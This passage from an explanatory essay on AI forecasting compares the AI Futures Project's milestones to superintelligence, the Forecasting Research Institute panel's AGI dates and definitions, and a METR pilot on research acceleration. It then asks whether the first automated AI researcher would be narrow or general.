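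That last gap contains the third link. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure it in "jumps", where one jump is the distance from the superhuman researcher to the superintelligent one. They allow a little less than one jump for a stricter standard, since superintelligence has to surpass the best people in a whole field and not just in one company. They allow about half a jump for extending the ability from AI research to everything else, because they expect that "lots of these skills will transfer to other domains". They raise the total slightly, to one and a half. The half jump is their judgement, and they cite no experiment on transfer to support it. Four professional forecasters made independent estimates for the first two gaps, but Kokotajlo and Lifland report none for this one.

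The size of the half jump matters less than the kind of obstacle it represents. On their central figures, people would need about 17 years of research to cross it, and AI working at 250 times human speed would need 25 days. If breadth took two whole jumps instead, people would need about 137 years, and AI would still finish in under seven months. So AI could close almost any gap quickly if more research is enough to close it. But if Reed is right that breadth depends on the outside world, dividing by 250 is a mistake, and the last gap could take years.

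In December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model's first milestone is an "automated coder", which can replace a company's whole coding staff. The model keeps the two researcher milestones, but with weaker requirements for speed and numbers. It also adds a milestone before superintelligence: a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The median date for a superhuman coder is three to five years later than in the earlier forecast, mostly because that forecast overestimated how much AI would speed up research before that point.

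The later stages also became less certain. The group now expects an intelligence explosion to depend mainly on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the median case, if only taste improved, each doubling of AI's research speed-up would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling is faster than the last. After adjusting for factors outside the model, Lifland gives a 30% chance that superintelligence follows the automated coder within a year and a 60% chance that it follows within three years.

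Even the first date, for the automated coder, depends heavily on one parameter, which controls whether growth in time horizons speeds up. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing this parameter could move the date from 2028 to 2049. The forecasters have since revised their model, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports slightly shorter timelines.

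The new model covers the third link in little more detail than the old one did. It mainly calculates how well AI does AI research, and its designers describe the step from there to general ability as "very rough". Their definition of the expert-level system also counts the ability to acquire skills, since the system must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months of preparation with a large technology company's resources. A specialised research system with no knowledge of those jobs could qualify if, within the three months, it could train good enough successors or learn the work itself.

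Neither sequence includes a milestone for general intelligence in the ordinary sense, the point at which a system matches the median person at most cognitive work. The AI Futures Project has largely given up the term "AGI". A superhuman AI researcher might be well past that point or far short of it. The new model places broad expert-level ability before superintelligence, so it does not support the literal claim that superintelligence comes before general intelligence.

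### When forecasters expect general intelligence

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, along with "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in forecasting competitions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median year is 2047.

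The 2050 estimate assumes that AGI will eventually arrive, so it makes AGI sound closer than the panel thinks it is. The panel gives AGI an 80% chance of ever arriving and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

The panel's definition of AGI is strict, so its date is compatible with AGI in the usual sense arriving much earlier. The system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. It must also be on sale and cost at most five times as much as a person. (A footnote to the same results instead describes the standard as beating top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.) An AI that matched the median person at most cognitive work would fall far short of this standard.

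Whether AGI comes before the feedback loop can depend on how AGI is defined. If an AI that can do most office work about as well as an average employee took over AI research and started the loop, AGI would have come first by the ordinary standard but not by the panel's. An unreleased superintelligence wouldn't count as AGI for the panel either, because nobody could buy it.

Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. The expert-level system in the AI Futures model has to meet a similarly high standard. Yet Kokotajlo, who uses "AGI" loosely for the later milestones, gives only a 6% chance that AGI still won't exist in 2050, while the panel's figures imply about 60%. The panel's forecasts also vary widely around the median. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and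 the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

The panel may be too cautious about the near future. Its median expert expected the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed. This is evidence only about programming, though, and doesn't show that the panel is too cautious about medicine or management.

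In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would triple in speed. This meant that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024, counting both computing and better algorithms. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The medians rose to 20.5% and 18% when participants were asked to suppose that AI had beaten people at open-ended research projects lasting a month. METR concludes that such a result would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. The study had only 18 participants, so this finding is tentative, but it favours testing AI on long projects rather than on a day's engineering, which neither group considered very informative.

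### Whether the first automated researcher would be narrow

The experts in the pilot generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, while the superforecasters were split. If the experts are right, a research system can't set off a rapid loop and stay specialised. However, METR didn't ask about this directly. The experts' assumption came out when they explained their forecasts, so it reflects how they pictured the future and doesn't test whether a narrow system could have the same effect.

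The wording of the 2025 interviews also left the question open. Field and colleagues asked about AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing the most advanced models, which could describe a general model or a specialised one. The interviewer told participants who hadn't read *AI 2027* that it described a rapid rise from roughly AGI to superintelligence, a sequence that starts with general intelligence.

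Some participants raised the subject themselves. The founder of a start-up said that current models are "spiky", excellent at mathematics and much weaker at creative writing, and suggested that rapid self-improvement would become more likely as the spikes evened out. A model with uneven abilities might get stuck wherever it lacked competence, which is an argument against the first two links for a narrow system. On the third link, a company researcher said that AI companies know far less about every other field than about AI, and so have strong reasons to trade with the rest of the world instead of automating everything themselves. Another company researcher thought that recursive self-improvement would improve abilities "across the board".

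Kokotajlo comes closest to expecting the narrow route. He thinks today's AI may be missing two human abilities, learning on the job and learning from few examples, but he isn't sure that automated research needs either. Much larger versions of current systems, trained on far more varied tasks, might do nearly all of the research without these abilities and then discover how to add them. Such a system would be weak at jobs that people learn through experience, but it might still match the median person at most cognitive work, which would make it an AGI with a serious gap.

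The workshop participants disagreed more explicitly about the third link. Some found it self-evident that AI able to do AI research would succeed at many other things. Others thought this ability would be far from enough without costly work to gather data and adapt the system to each new field. Toner and colleagues say such an AI could be narrow or general. In their view, the speed of its wider effects depends on how many examples it needs to learn a new task and whether it can avoid long rounds of trial and error in the real world. They propose measuring whether AI gets better at learning from few examples as research becomes more automated, and how well training in simulation carries over to real work.

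Forecasters could also answer a more direct question. On the day an AI can first carry on AI research without human researchers, what share of other cognitive jobs could it do at least as well as the median worker, and what share could it do three months later? A low first answer would mean they expect a narrow system, and a much higher second answer would mean they expect it to broaden quickly.
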